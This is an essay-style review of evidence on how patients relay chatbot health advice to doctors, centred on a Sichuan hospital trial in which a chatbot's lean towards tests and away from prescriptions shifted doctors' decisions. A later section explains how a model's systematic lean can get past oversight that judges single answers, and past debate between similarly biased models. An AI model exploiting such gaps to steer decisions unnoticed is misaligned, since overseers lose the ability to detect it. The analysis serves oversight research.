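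A crude version of this response circulated online in China in October 2026. 人民网's *医生被豆包们逼得坐不住了？* (2026) describes a picture of a clinic notice that told patients not to ask the clinic's doctors for their opinion if they already had a diagnosis from Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot. The notice may well have been a joke, and patients could get round such a rule by not mentioning Doubao.

Some patients hide the source even without a notice. Many of Ding and Wang's interviewees presented a chatbot's suggestions as their own thoughts, and one feared that the doctor would take AI use as a sign of distrust and treat them differently. Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, heard similar fears of judgement from some of the 20 patients they interviewed in Türkiye. Ding and Wang also report that their interviewees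 who disclosed generally got a constructive response and a fuller explanation. So the fear may be exaggerated, but people who expected a good reaction were probably the most willing to disclose.

### What doctors report since chatbots arrived

Almalki and AlMubarak (2026), in *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, surveyed 393 doctors in Saudi Arabia in January and February 2026. In the previous six months, 262 of them had seen a patient who used AI for health information. Of these 262, 79.4% agreed that they spent more time when patients presented such information, and 3.4% disagreed. In the same group, 65.7% said patients' use of AI made clinical decisions more challenging.

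The 79% from the Saudi survey and the 38% from 2003 don't show that chatbots have doubled the burden, because the surveys asked different questions. Murray and colleagues asked about one particular visit and let doctors say that it had become more or less efficient. The Saudi doctors responded to a general statement that they spent more time, and people tend to agree with statements that researchers put to them. Almalki and AlMubarak also shared their questionnaire on social media and asked doctors to pass it on, which may have attracted those with strong feelings about AI.

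A harder decision can also be better for the patient, for example when the patient raises a possible diagnosis that the doctor had overlooked. About three quarters of the 262 doctors said they discussed the AI information with the patient. They probably didn't have much faith in it, since only 20% of the full sample considered such information reliable. Of all 393 doctors, including those who had not recently met such a patient, 40.5% thought AI tools had a positive influence on the doctor-patient relationship and 29.2% disagreed.

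Accounts from South Korea show that AI can save one doctor time and take up more of another's. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, Kim, An and colleagues (2026) analysed written answers from 311 psychiatrists and trainees. One described a patient who regularly talked through problems with an AI model, then brought a summary to the clinic and asked for the psychiatrist's opinion. The psychiatrist thought this made efficient use of a short appointment, but added that the patient was highly intelligent.

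Another respondent saw a patient who was furious with their own psychiatrist because ChatGPT had suggested a different diagnosis. The psychiatrist was right. The patient had told ChatGPT only about the symptoms they were willing to acknowledge, so its suggestion was based on an incomplete account. The Oxford study measured this same loss of information between user and model, but here a second doctor had to deal with the consequences.

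The first patient brought a summary and a question, while the second had already reached a conclusion. The Toronto doctors had made a similar distinction between people who wanted to learn and people who had made up their minds. But the two patients' stories are single anecdotes from a survey that invited memorable ones, and the study does not report how often patients saved their psychiatrists time or took up more of it.

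### Three jobs that take time

Doctors who say that a relayed claim takes more time may mean that they have to work out what the model said, judge whether it is right, or explain to the patient why they won't act on it. The surveys don't separate these three tasks, although each would need a different remedy.

The first job is hard when the patient brings too little or too much. The surgeon who was told to remove at least 30 lymph nodes would have had to ask where that number came from. One of the Toronto doctors described a patient who brought a package of 60 sheets. A chatbot can produce a long document much faster than a patient could once have collected and printed one.

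Complaints that patients write with AI can create extra work for British family doctors and their staff. Pye (2026), in *‘Please complain in your own words’ rather than relying on AI*, reports on guidance that began with a doctors' committee in Gloucestershire. The guidance warns that AI tools can make a complaint longer than necessary, add untrue details and cite laws that do not apply. Staff may then have to phone the patient to check what happened, which delays the reply. Complaints differ from medical claims, but in both cases someone has to recover the facts from text that a model has reworked.

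Patients and AI companies want the doctor to judge the claim, so time spent on that is not wasted. Judging it can be quick when an examination settles the matter. It takes longer when the claim is outside the doctor's field or the source is unfamiliar, and the Toronto doctors complained that they did not know which websites to trust. A chatbot is a harder source to assess because the doctor can't look up the conversation as they could a web page.

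Doctors can spend longer explaining a refusal than deciding on it. One Toronto doctor called this work "damage control", because it meant undoing what the patient had learned before teaching them something else. Consistent with this, Murray and colleagues found that 59% of the doctors who refused reported a less efficient visit, compared with 27% of those who did everything the patient wanted. But refusals also tended to involve information the doctor thought inaccurate, so some of the difference may come from time spent judging the claim.

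A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that, of the doctors who reported a less efficient visit, about 55% had done part of what the patient wanted and 28% had refused. Outright refusals were therefore too rare to account for most of the lost time. Partial agreement may be slow because the doctor has to negotiate which part to do and still explain why they won't do the rest.

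The judge in a debate experiment only evaluates the claim, which is the second of the doctor's three jobs. The judge doesn't have to reconstruct what a model said from someone else's memory or persuade a worried person to accept the answer. A planner who used the judge's time to estimate how many experts are needed to check relayed claims would therefore probably hire too few.

### What researchers have timed

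Nobody seems to have published timings of visits at which patients themselves relay a chatbot's claims, so the evidence on those visits consists of people's impressions. Impressions of time also vary among doctors. Moick and Terlutter (2012), in *Physicians' Motives for Professional Internet Use and Differences in Attitudes*, sorted 287 German doctors into four types by their reasons for using the internet at work. The types differed significantly in how much time they thought an internet-informed patient needed. Either these doctors handled such patients differently, or their feelings about the internet affected their estimates.

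The best timing data for a related situation come from a randomised trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and sent a referral report directly to the specialist. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which included 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used the chatbot by themselves and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it.

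The specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each of the chatbot's reports, compared with 4 seconds on the control reports, which gave only the patient's age and sex. Even counting this reading time, the chatbot saved a little over a minute per patient, or about 24%. Patients who used the chatbot also found it easier to communicate with the doctor, but patients knew whether they had used it, which may have influenced their ratings.

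This result shows that bringing a chatbot into a consultation doesn't have to make it longer. The specialists received an organised report from a system built to collect a medical history, so they had little to reconstruct and didn't have to interpret a patient's paraphrase. We can't tell from the trial how much of the saving came from the report, because patients had also just spent three and a half minutes answering questions about their illness, which may have helped them describe it more quickly.

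Two other studies suggest the opposite, though neither involved a patient's chatbot. *Association between cancer risk assessment tool use and GP consultation duration* found that family doctors' consultations lasted 3.96 minutes longer (95% confidence interval 3.45 to 4.47) when software raised an alert about the patient's cancer risk, after adjusting for the time of day, the doctor's workload and whether the consultation took place by phone. This is the closest we have to a measurement of the extra time doctors spend responding to a machine's suggestion. It is probably too high, because a patient whose symptoms set off a cancer alert would need a longer appointment anyway.

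In the other study, *Implementation and Evaluation of a Social Networking Service–Based Mobile Patient-Generated Health Data*, patients could send information about their health to the clinic before a visit. Visits lasted a median of 292 seconds for those who did and 250 seconds for those who did not. The gap was wider among new patients, at 288 against 216 seconds. But the researchers had timings for only 400 of 751 patients, and had many more of them for patients who sent information than for those who didn't, so the difference may not be real.

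Extra time is also a bigger problem in some clinics than in others. The doctors Murray and colleagues surveyed saw a median of 80 patients a week in 32 hours of face-to-face work, or about 24 minutes per patient. If judging a machine's suggestion takes four minutes, an American doctor of that era could have fit it into the appointment, but in the Chinese hospitals it would have nearly doubled the appointment's length.

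Patients can also relay claims in writing, and doctors often answer messages outside working hours. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* cites a 157% increase in patient messages over pre-pandemic levels. It attributes the increase to the pandemic, and there seems to be no published count of messages that a chatbot wrote or prompted. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* describes two planned randomised trials that may provide better timings of visits. Patients in the trials will receive AI-simplified versions of their medical documents. The researchers think patients might ask more questions, or doctors might need to repeat fewer basic explanations, and will time the consultations to see which effect is larger.

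### When the chatbot and the doctor agree

A chatbot can also increase a patient's trust in the doctor. One of Ding and Wang's interviewees had persistent stomach pain and suspected a virus that was in the news. A chatbot attributed the pain to recent meals, and a doctor later did too. Because the two agreed and contradicted the patient's theory, the patient accepted the diagnosis more readily and trusted the doctor more. Other interviewees used a chatbot after the appointment to understand a hurried explanation, and some then stopped suspecting that the doctor had ordered unnecessary treatment.

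The survey results fit these accounts, but the associations are modest. On five-point scales, each extra point of agreement between AI and doctor was associated with 0.15 points more trust in doctors, and each extra point of understanding with 0.20 points more. Ding and Wang did not adjust for age, health or anything else about the respondents. People who tend to give high ratings would score high on all these scales, which alone would produce a positive association. The Korean psychiatrists also saw trust rise in their clinics when the chatbot and the doctor agreed, and fall when they disagreed.

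Whether a patient should trust a doctor more when a chatbot agrees depends on how independent the two opinions are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors answer a yes-or-no question correctly 85% of the time and chatbots 70%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The doctor is then right 93% of the time when the two agree and 71% of the time when they disagree. So it is reasonable for a patient to become somewhat less sure of a diagnosis after a chatbot contradicts it, but the patient should still side with the doctor.

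The calculation changes if the patient gave the chatbot a one-sided account, as the angry patient in Korea did. If that lowers the chatbot's accuracy to 50%, no better than a coin toss, the doctor is right 85% of the time whether or not the chatbot agrees. Agreement also means less if the doctor heard the chatbot's suggestion first and gave it too much weight (*anchoring*). The patient would then feel reassured by the agreement even though the doctor's opinion wasn't independent of the chatbot's.

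Doctors still have some authority when they disagree with a chatbot. Ding and Wang's respondents rated doctors slightly above AI chatbots as a source of health information (3.82 against 3.66 out of 5). The cancer patients in Türkiye said that a chatbot's reassurance soon wore off and that lasting reassurance came mainly from their doctor. But an oncologist from the clinic conducted those interviews, so patients may have been reluctant to say anything else.

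A doctor who disagrees with a chatbot can lose a patient's trust whether the doctor is right or wrong. One of Ding and Wang's interviewees had radiating pain, and a chatbot suggested that it could be shingles. The first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination, which may have been a reasonable precaution. The patient trusted that doctor less after the examination found nothing wrong with the breast and a second doctor confirmed that shingles can cause such pain. The patient in Korea relied only on ChatGPT's answer to an incomplete list of symptoms, and stopped trusting a psychiatrist whose diagnosis was correct.

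## Do experts decide differently when the client has consulted a chatbot first?

A randomised trial, unlike a survey, can show what a doctor would have decided if the same patient had arrived without an AI answer. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one from a large public hospital in China's Sichuan province, which offered some outpatients a chatbot before their appointments for a month in the summer of 2025. Doctors wrote fewer prescriptions and ordered more tests for the patients who were offered the chatbot. The chatbot's advice had also leaned towards fewer prescriptions and more tests.

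The patients' average age was 45 and 44% were farmers, so most had probably rarely used chatbots before. They book specialists directly, without first seeing a family doctor who could interpret their symptoms, and a consultation at this hospital lasts about nine minutes. A chatbot's explanation may therefore have mattered more to them than it would to patients with a regular doctor.

### How the trial worked

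The researchers first randomly assigned the hospital's 179 outpatient doctors, 117 to an exposed group and 62 to an unexposed group. Then, when a patient booked online with an exposed doctor, a second random draw determined whether the patient received a link to the chatbot. The link arrived straight after the booking, about a day before the visit on average, and a separate message from the hospital encouraged the patient to use it. Patients of unexposed doctors never received a link. Nobody told the doctors about the experiment.

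This produced 11,666 completed visits to exposed doctors, 5,828 with the offer and 5,838 without. The same doctors saw both groups, so a difference between the groups shows the offer's effect. Another 6,010 visits were to unexposed doctors. If meeting chatbot users had changed how the exposed doctors treated everyone, their patients without the offer would have fared differently from the unexposed doctors' patients.

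When offered the chatbot, patients used it before 998 of the 5,828 visits (17.1%). Those who used it were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital than those who did not.

The team had registered its plans in advance in *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025). The registration listed tests and prescriptions among the main outcomes but did not predict whether either would rise or fall, and it did not mention comparing doctors by their attitudes. Selective reporting is therefore less of a concern for the overall effects than for the findings about which doctors changed. The registration also listed visit length as an outcome, but the 2026 paper gives no result for it.

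### What the chatbot advised

*Directional advice* systematically favours some choices over others. To look for it, Chen and colleagues analysed 1,192 exchanges (one patient message and the chatbot's reply) from 956 visits. They searched the text for mentions of tests and medicines, then used GPT-4o to judge whether each of the chatbot's mentions recommended the test or medicine and whether it included a caution.

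The chatbot usually raised these subjects itself. Two thirds of the patients' messages described symptoms and asked what was wrong. Only 8.5% mentioned a test and 11.4% a medicine, yet the chatbot brought up tests in 58.2% of its replies and medicines in 58.9%. Its stance depended heavily on the subject:

| What the chatbot mentioned | Recommended without caution | Recommended with caution | Caution only |
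|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 94.5% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 3.8% | 3.8% | 87.0% |
| Antibiotics | 7.8% | 13.4% | 74.2% |
| Other medicines | 19.1% | 44.2% | 25.5% |

(In the remaining mentions, the chatbot gave neither a recommendation nor a caution.) So the chatbot mostly discouraged Chinese medicine and antibiotics. It recommended other medicines in 63% of mentions, but usually with a warning about side effects, dosage or self-medication.

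The scoring rules probably widen the contrast a little. A sentence that listed tests and their purposes counted as a recommendation, but one that told the patient to ask a doctor about a drug did not. Some of the contrast also reflects sensible medicine, since a patient who takes leftover antibiotics before being examined runs a bigger risk than one who has a blood count.

Other chatbots leaned the same way. The researchers sent the opening messages from the logs to six widely used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. When the models mentioned a test, they recommended it without caution 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. For medicines, the figure ranged from 10% to 56%. GPT-4o had the highest, partly because it often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" something, which counted as a recommendation.

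Chen and colleagues think that developers' fear of liability explains the pattern. A developer could be sued if its model recommends a harmful drug, but patients and the health system pay if it recommends an unnecessary test. OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an aim. The researchers also argue that models from different developers would not differ so much if the caution simply reflected medical evidence.

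That argument shows that the strength of the caution depends on how a developer builds and trains a model. It doesn't show that liability is the reason, because a developer who cared only about users' safety would also want warnings about drugs. Nor does it explain why the models all tend to recommend tests, which they could have learned from ordinary medical writing. But the effect on patients is the same whatever the cause.

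### What changed at the visit

These are the effects of the offer and the estimated effects of actually using the chatbot, in percentage points:

| Outcome of the visit | Average for all visits | Effect of the offer | Estimated effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +16 |
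| Return within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 | −7 |

The first four effects are statistically significant. The published standard errors give 95% confidence intervals of about 3.4 to 5.8 points for the offer's effect on prescribing and about 1.1 to 4.3 points for its effect on testing. Some patients visited several times and could get the offer at one visit but not another. When the researchers kept only each patient's first visit, prescribing fell by 3.7 points and testing rose by 3.6, so repeat visitors don't explain the result. Total spending per visit did not change detectably.

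The last column assumes that the offer made no difference to the 82.9% of patients who ignored it. The whole 4.6-point drop would then come from the 17.1% who used the chatbot, which implies a drop of about 27 points among them (4.6 / 0.171). The same division turns the 2.7-point rise in testing into a rise of about 16 points.

Although the offer was randomised, it may have affected people who ignored the link. The hospital's message encouraged patients to prepare, and some may have done so with a search engine or a chatbot already on their phone. If the message led as many patients to look things up elsewhere as to use the link, with the same effect on their visits, the effect per person would be half as large, at 13 or 14 points.

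Another reason to be wary of the 27-point estimate is that more than 80% of the conversations consisted of one message and one reply. If chatbot users would otherwise have received prescriptions at the average rate of 87%, the estimate implies that using the chatbot cut their rate to about 60%. That is possible, especially in a hospital where doctors prescribe something at nearly every visit, but it would be a remarkable effect for a single reply. The estimate also describes only people who chose to use the chatbot, and might not hold for the older patients who ignored it. The effect of offering the chatbot is a safer estimate because it requires no assumption about the people who ignored it.

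### Which doctors changed their decisions

After the trial, Chen and colleagues asked the doctors how helpful they found medical knowledge that patients acquire elsewhere, and whether patients should closely follow doctors' recommendations. The offer affected decisions more when the doctor welcomed patients' knowledge and less when the doctor stressed authority:

| The doctor's view | Effect of the offer on prescribing | Effect of the offer on testing |
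|---|---|---|
| Finds patients' outside knowledge "very helpful" | −10.4 | +9.4 |
| Does not | −3.5 | +0.7 |
| Strongly agrees that patients should follow recommendations | −3.2 | +1.5 |
| Does not | −6.8 | +4.6 |

Chen and colleagues describe the effects as largely absent among doctors who stress authority. That is fair for testing, but these doctors still prescribed 3.2 points less when the patient had been offered the chatbot. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that doctors who found patients' knowledge very helpful handled about a fifth of the visits. If so, they account for around three quarters of the extra testing but less than half of the drop in prescribing.

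One possible reason is that patients have more control over drugs than over tests. A patient can tell even a strict doctor that they don't want antibiotics, and the doctor has little to gain from writing a prescription that the patient won't fill. But the patient can't get a test unless the doctor agrees.

Doctors who had prescribed more before the trial also cut back more. Prescribing of Chinese medicine fell by 2.8 points among doctors who had been above their department's median for it, and by 0.5 points among the others. For antibiotics, the drops were 2.2 and 0.3 points. The heavier prescribers had more prescriptions to cut, and perhaps more that they were willing to give up when a patient seemed reluctant.

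The split by attitude is less reliable than the main result. The doctors answered the attitude questions after a month in which some had met chatbot users, and a few good or bad experiences could have affected their answers. Doctors who welcome patients' knowledge may also differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as the conditions they treat. The split by earlier prescribing avoids the first problem because it uses records from before the trial.

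### What happened to everyone else

The exposed doctors treated their other patients no differently than unexposed doctors treated theirs. After the offer ended, the gap between exposed and unexposed doctors disappeared. So the doctors responded to the individual patients who had used the chatbot and didn't adopt its recommendations as their own. But each doctor saw only about nine chatbot users in a month on average (998 visits across 117 doctors). Doctors might change their general practice if half their patients had consulted a chatbot.

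Most patients book only a day or so ahead, so the chatbot should have made a difference almost at once, but the trial's first week shows no effect. The effects on prescribing and testing appear from the second week. Weekly estimates are noisy, so the delay may be chance.

The chatbot may have had a lasting effect on patients. Between October and December 2025, months after their links had expired, patients who had been offered the chatbot at their first visit were 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test at a later visit. This result is only marginally significant, and Chen and colleagues call it suggestive. The difference in prescribing had disappeared.

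Patients who got the offer were slightly less satisfied with their visits and less likely to say they would follow the doctor's advice fully. In a survey shortly afterwards, 83.3% said they were very satisfied, compared with about 86% of the other patients, and 84.5% said they intended to follow the advice fully, compared with 90%. After adjustment for the doctor and the patient's characteristics, the gap in intended compliance was 4.1 points and still statistically significant, but the gap in satisfaction was not significant. Only about 11% of visits with an offer led to a survey response, compared with nearly 14% of those without one, so the patients who replied may have differed between the two groups.

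Hospital records show no matching change in behaviour. Patients with and without the offer were about equally likely to buy prescribed drugs and complete the tests. This doesn't quite rule out a loss of compliance, because a patient who objected to a drug during the visit may have left without a prescription for it, and the records would not show that refusal.

The exposed doctors seemed to find their patients easier to talk to. Of these doctors, 36.7% described communication as very smooth, compared with 30.6% of the unexposed doctors, and 24.8% said patients described their symptoms very clearly, compared with 19.4%. The exposed doctors also rated their patients as less compliant, by 5.7 points.

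These comparisons are weak because a gap of five or six points amounts to only three or four doctors in the unexposed group. The doctors also rated their patients in general, and chatbot users made up fewer than one in ten of the exposed doctors' visits in the trial. If the difference is real, it may mean that a well-prepared patient saves the doctor effort but also expects more explanation than nine minutes allow.

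### What the doctors were responding to

The trial has good records of what the chatbot told patients and what doctors decided, but none of what patients and doctors said to each other. A patient could have changed the doctor's decision by relaying a claim ("the AI said I shouldn't take antibiotics for this"), asking for a blood test without mentioning the chatbot, describing their symptoms better, or asking more questions and seeming less willing to accept whatever the doctor proposed.

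Of the surveyed patients who had used the chatbot, 80.6% said they told their doctor they had used it. This is far above the disclosure rate in the rare-disease survey, perhaps because the hospital had supplied the chatbot and patients had less reason to expect disapproval. People who answer a survey about a visit may also be unusually forthcoming. Even if the figure is right, patients who mentioned using the chatbot may not have told the doctor what it wrote.

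Relayed claims may not explain the chatbot's whole effect on prescribing. Using the chatbot reduced Chinese-medicine prescribing by an estimated 13 points, but the logs show that it mentioned Chinese medicine in only 11% of its replies (about 131), which came from at most 14% of the conversations. For relayed warnings to explain the whole drop, nearly all the patients who read about Chinese medicine would have had to be due to receive it and then talk the doctor out of it. The estimate is imprecise, and the drop could be as small as 5 points, but a more general change in the patients seems likely. Reading warnings about one drug may have made them warier of all drugs.

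Merely seeming well informed might have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier Chinese study, without chatbots, in which doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics to patients who showed some knowledge of them, and treated those patients less politely. So any good source of information could have caused part of the fall in prescribing, whatever it recommended. This explanation fits the rise in testing less well.

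To show that a chatbot's lean affects doctors' decisions, a trial would need two chatbots with different leans. The six-model comparison suggests these would be easy to find, since some models recommend medicines without caution several times as often as others. If doctors prescribed more to patients who had used the less cautious model, the content of the advice would be the likely cause.

Doctors may also have ordered the extra tests to protect themselves, because they worried that less deferential patients would complain or sue. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from doctors granting patients' requests. They think requests are the more likely explanation, because the increase came mainly from doctors who welcomed patients' knowledge, and defensive doctors presumably wouldn't welcome it.

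Experts can also react to the fact that a client consulted an AI, whatever the answer was. Monash University's *Revealed* reports that financial and travel advisers often felt offended by this and were less motivated to work with the client.

Researchers can isolate the effect of a relayed claim by scripting what the patient says. *AI-assisted decision making* (He and Xia, 2023) describes a plan to do this with patients who tell online doctors what an AI suggested. *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis* (Burtch, 2026) registered a field experiment that also varies the source of the suggestion. The experiment randomly assigns doctors who consult online to one of three opening messages, in which the patient suggests no diagnosis, passes on a diagnosis from an AI, or passes on a recommendation from a friend of a friend. An AI system then plays the patient for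 the rest of the conversation, using the same patient profile in all three groups.

Comparing a suggestion from an AI with the same suggestion from a friend of a friend can show whether the source affects doctors' decisions. If doctors change their decisions equally for both, they are responding to having heard a suggestion at all. If they respond differently, disclosing the source could help or harm the decision even when the suggestion is the same. Burtch plans to score each doctor's diagnosis and recommended care against the correct answer, which the Sichuan trial could not do, and to measure how quickly doctors reply and what they write.

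The registration doesn't specify whether the suggested diagnosis will be right. If it is, a high score won't show that doctors can catch an AI's errors. The planned size is 96 to 320 doctors per group. With 96, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of at least around 20 percentage points in the share of correct diagnoses. With 320, it could detect a difference of around 11 points. Data collection was due to end in early 2026, but Burtch does not seem to have published any results.

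### Whether the care was better

The Sichuan patients may have benefited, because Chinese hospitals have long overprescribed. Drugs made up about 70% of outpatient spending in public hospitals between 2014 and 2019, and overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. The doctors who prescribed the most Chinese medicine and antibiotics cut back the most. If many of the prescriptions they dropped were unnecessary, the chatbot's caution did some good.

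But nobody reviewed the individual cases. Some of the missing prescriptions may have been for drugs the patients needed, and some of the extra tests may have found nothing and led to more tests. The drop in return visits is only marginally significant, and it is not significant when the analysis allows for similarities among patients of the same doctor. Fewer return visits also wouldn't necessarily mean better health, because patients who felt reassured, or who were disappointed and went to another hospital, would have returned less often too. Chen and colleagues don't claim to know whether patients were better or worse off.

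ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, also leaned towards tests in a study described by UNSW (2025). The study included 384 consultations with simulated patients who had asthma or unstable angina, a heart condition that causes chest pain. ERNIE Bot recommended unnecessary laboratory tests in 91.9% of them and inappropriate medicines in 57.8%, so doctors can't count on every chatbot to be cautious about drugs. Some of the difference from the Sichuan chatbot may be because ERNIE Bot was managing the patient's illness rather than preparing people to see a doctor. If the extra tests that patients ask for are often unnecessary, a doctor who welcomes patients' suggestions is at a disadvantage.

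### A lean without a false statement

For oversight, the most useful lesson doesn't depend on whether the patients benefited. A model's systematic lean can pass through a lay user and a competent expert into the final decision without a single false statement. It is true that antibiotics have side effects and that people shouldn't take them without advice. It is usually reasonable to suggest a blood count for a fever that won't go away. A doctor who checked each of these claims would find nothing to correct. (The chatbot presumably made some false statements as well. The researchers didn't grade its accuracy, but the lean doesn't rely on errors.)

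An individual doctor also has almost no chance of noticing the effect. During the month, the average exposed doctor saw about 50 patients who had received the offer. Because of the offer, roughly two fewer of them got a prescription and one more got a test. Doctors' caseloads vary by more than that from month to month, so the pattern showed up only in a comparison of thousands of visits.

The researchers easily found the same lean on the model's side, using about 1,200 exchanges and a simple scoring scheme. A developer with access to its own logs could do the same in an afternoon. Looking at many of a model's outputs together can therefore reveal a lean that even a perfect judgement of each output would miss. An expert who receives relayed claims has neither the logs nor the comparison group.

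This is a problem for scalable oversight methods in which a judge decides whether a single answer is right. A model could be judged right every time and still push thousands of decisions the same way through what it mentions and where it adds warnings. In a debate, the opposing model could point out that its rival never discusses the cost of unnecessary medical tests. But all six models in the comparison recommended tests just as readily, so two debaters with the same tendency might never raise that objection.

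The findings from this hospital apply only partly to AI oversight. Like the ophthalmologist, these doctors were treating patients, not auditing a chatbot, and a checker assigned to look for one-sided advice might do better. The lean probably also had the most effect where the right decision was unclear. A hospital that prescribes something at 87% of visits must write many prescriptions that a doctor could reasonably have left out, and a small push can change those decisions. It would have less effect on a decision with a clear right answer, such as whether to operate on a detached retina.

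A doctor who knew that the chatbot tends to recommend tests could allow for it. The Sichuan chatbot recommended tests in about 57% of its replies, while the hospital's doctors ordered one at 23% of visits. Because the chatbot suggests tests so often, hearing that it suggested one should change a doctor's mind very little. But to make this correction, the doctor has to know how often the chatbot gives other patients the same advice, and the patient doesn't know that either.

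## Can a relayed suggestion lead an expert into error?

A patient's suggestion can lead to a wrong decision in three ways. The doctor may give in to a request without agreeing with it. The doctor may anchor on the suggestion and come to believe it. Or the doctor may dismiss a correct claim because it came from a patient or a chatbot. Most of the experiments on these errors predate chatbots, and the suggestions came from advertisements, family members or other doctors. But unlike the Sichuan researchers, these researchers usually knew the right answer to each case, so they could tell whether a suggestion helped or did harm.

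### Giving in to a request

Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, sent actors posing as patients to 152 family doctors and internists in three American cities. The doctors had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors, and they suspected an actor in only 13% of visits. Some actors described major depression, for which antidepressants are a standard treatment. Others described an adjustment disorder, a low mood after a stressful event, for which the case for a drug is much weaker. In each role, about a third of the actors asked for an advertised drug by name, a third asked about medication in general and a third asked for nothing.

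| What the patient asked for | Antidepressant for major depression | Antidepressant for adjustment disorder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 10% | 21 points |
| Medication in general | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| An advertised brand | 53% | 55% | −2 points |

Patients' requests corrected some of doctors' errors and caused others. When depressed patients asked for nothing, doctors offered minimally acceptable care (an antidepressant, a referral to a mental health specialist or a follow-up within two weeks) in 56% of visits. That rose to 90% when patients asked for a drug by brand name and 98% when they made a general request for medication. But the same requests made doctors about four to five times as likely to prescribe for an adjustment disorder.

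The last column shows how well the prescriptions tracked the patient's condition. Doctors distinguished the two conditions at least as well after a general request as after none, but after a brand request they prescribed about equally often for both. Each of the six groups had only about 50 visits, so the differences are imprecisely estimated, but a rough calculation suggests the contrast between general and brand requests is unlikely to be due to chance.

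A general request may work better because it raises a question that the doctor has to look into. *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression* (deGier, 2006) describes a later study by the same team that supports this. Patients who made a general request were more likely to get a thorough evaluation for depression than those who named a brand or asked for nothing. Doctors were also more likely to ask them about suicidal acts or impulses.

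To test the effect of requests for painkillers, McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2014) showed 192 primary care doctors from six US states films of actors playing patients and asked what they would prescribe. One patient had symptoms of sciatica, a pain that runs from the lower back down the leg. Of the doctors whose patient asked for oxycodone, a strong opioid, 19.8% would have prescribed it, compared with 1% of those whose patient just wanted help with the pain. For a patient with arthritis of the knee, 53% would have prescribed the brand-name drug Celebrex when the patient asked for it and 24% when the patient didn't.

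In the oxycodone "request", the patient only mentioned having taken a pill left over from a spouse's dental surgery and said that it had really worked. Fischer, McKinlay and colleagues (2017), in *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior*, analysed interviews with the same doctors and found that this remark did not significantly change how many would prescribe a narcotic painkiller of any kind (66% with it, 55% without). So the remark mostly led doctors to prescribe a stronger drug instead of a weaker one.

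Prescriptions alone don't show whether a doctor gave in or changed their mind. In the antidepressant trial, some doctors evidently changed their minds. According to the US National Institute of Mental Health, requests also made doctors more likely to record a mental health diagnosis (88% with a request and 65% without for depression, and 50% and 18% for adjustment disorder). But doctors also give in without changing their minds. CIDRAP's *Study finds patient pressure can sway antibiotic prescribing* describes an experiment in which doctors were more willing to prescribe antibiotics when the patient's side expected them, even though they put the probability of a bacterial infection at around 40%, the same as doctors who read a version without the pressure.

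This difference matters to anyone who relies on the expert as a check. A doctor who gives in still knows the claim is doubtful and could say so if asked, but one who has come to believe a wrong claim can't report the error.

A patient can also push a doctor away from a bad habit. In *Patient knowledge and antibiotic abuse*, Currie and colleagues (2011) sent pairs of actors with the same flu-like complaints to the same Chinese doctors. One actor in each pair asked a question that showed some knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate, and the other only described the symptoms. Doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics to the knowledgeable patients and told them more about side effects, but treated them less politely. Currie and colleagues conclude that antibiotic overuse in China comes largely from the doctors, not from patients who demand the drugs. These doctors prescribed too much, while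 the American doctors often did too little for depression, so the value of a patient's push depends on what the doctor would have done without it.

Some patients want their doctor to push back on their suggestions. In *Why Physician Guidance Matters* (2019), Anson Au writes that he found several plausible diagnoses online, including meningitis, after a night of severe pain. His doctor then suggested tests based entirely on those self-diagnoses. The tests were long and costly and did not find the problem, and the symptoms went away on their own. Au trusted the doctor less afterward. In Murray and colleagues' survey, none of the doctors who did everything the patient wanted thought the relationship had suffered, and Au's doctor might well have thought the same of theirs.

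### Anchoring on one suggestion

In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when a patient passes on a wrong diagnosis. Medical students and doctors in Basel examined a mannequin that breathed, had a pulse and spoke with the voice of a hidden doctor. The simulated patient was having a heart attack. He smoked a pack a day and had a pressing pain behind the breastbone that spread to his left elbow and neck, but gave these details only when asked.

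The patient began by explaining that he had phoned his family doctor, who had told him to go to hospital. In the control version, the doctor had only called it an emergency, while in another the doctor had wrongly diagnosed a pulmonary embolism. Participants therefore heard the wrong diagnosis second-hand from a patient, as they would if he had got it from a chatbot.

Twenty of the 21 doctors who heard no diagnosis recognised the heart attack, compared with only 15 of the 23 who heard the wrong one, although the second group had five minutes instead of four. Six of the other eight repeated the family doctor's mistake. Fourth-year students who heard the wrong diagnosis did far worse. Only 27% of them were right and 60% settled on an embolism, while 92% of the students in the control group were right.

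The suggestion also changed what the doctors did. Those who heard about an embolism were more likely to order a blood test for clots (52% compared with 17%) and less likely to give nitroglycerine, a drug that relieves heart pain (21% compared with 76%). Doctors who asked whether the pain spread were much more likely to reach the right diagnosis.

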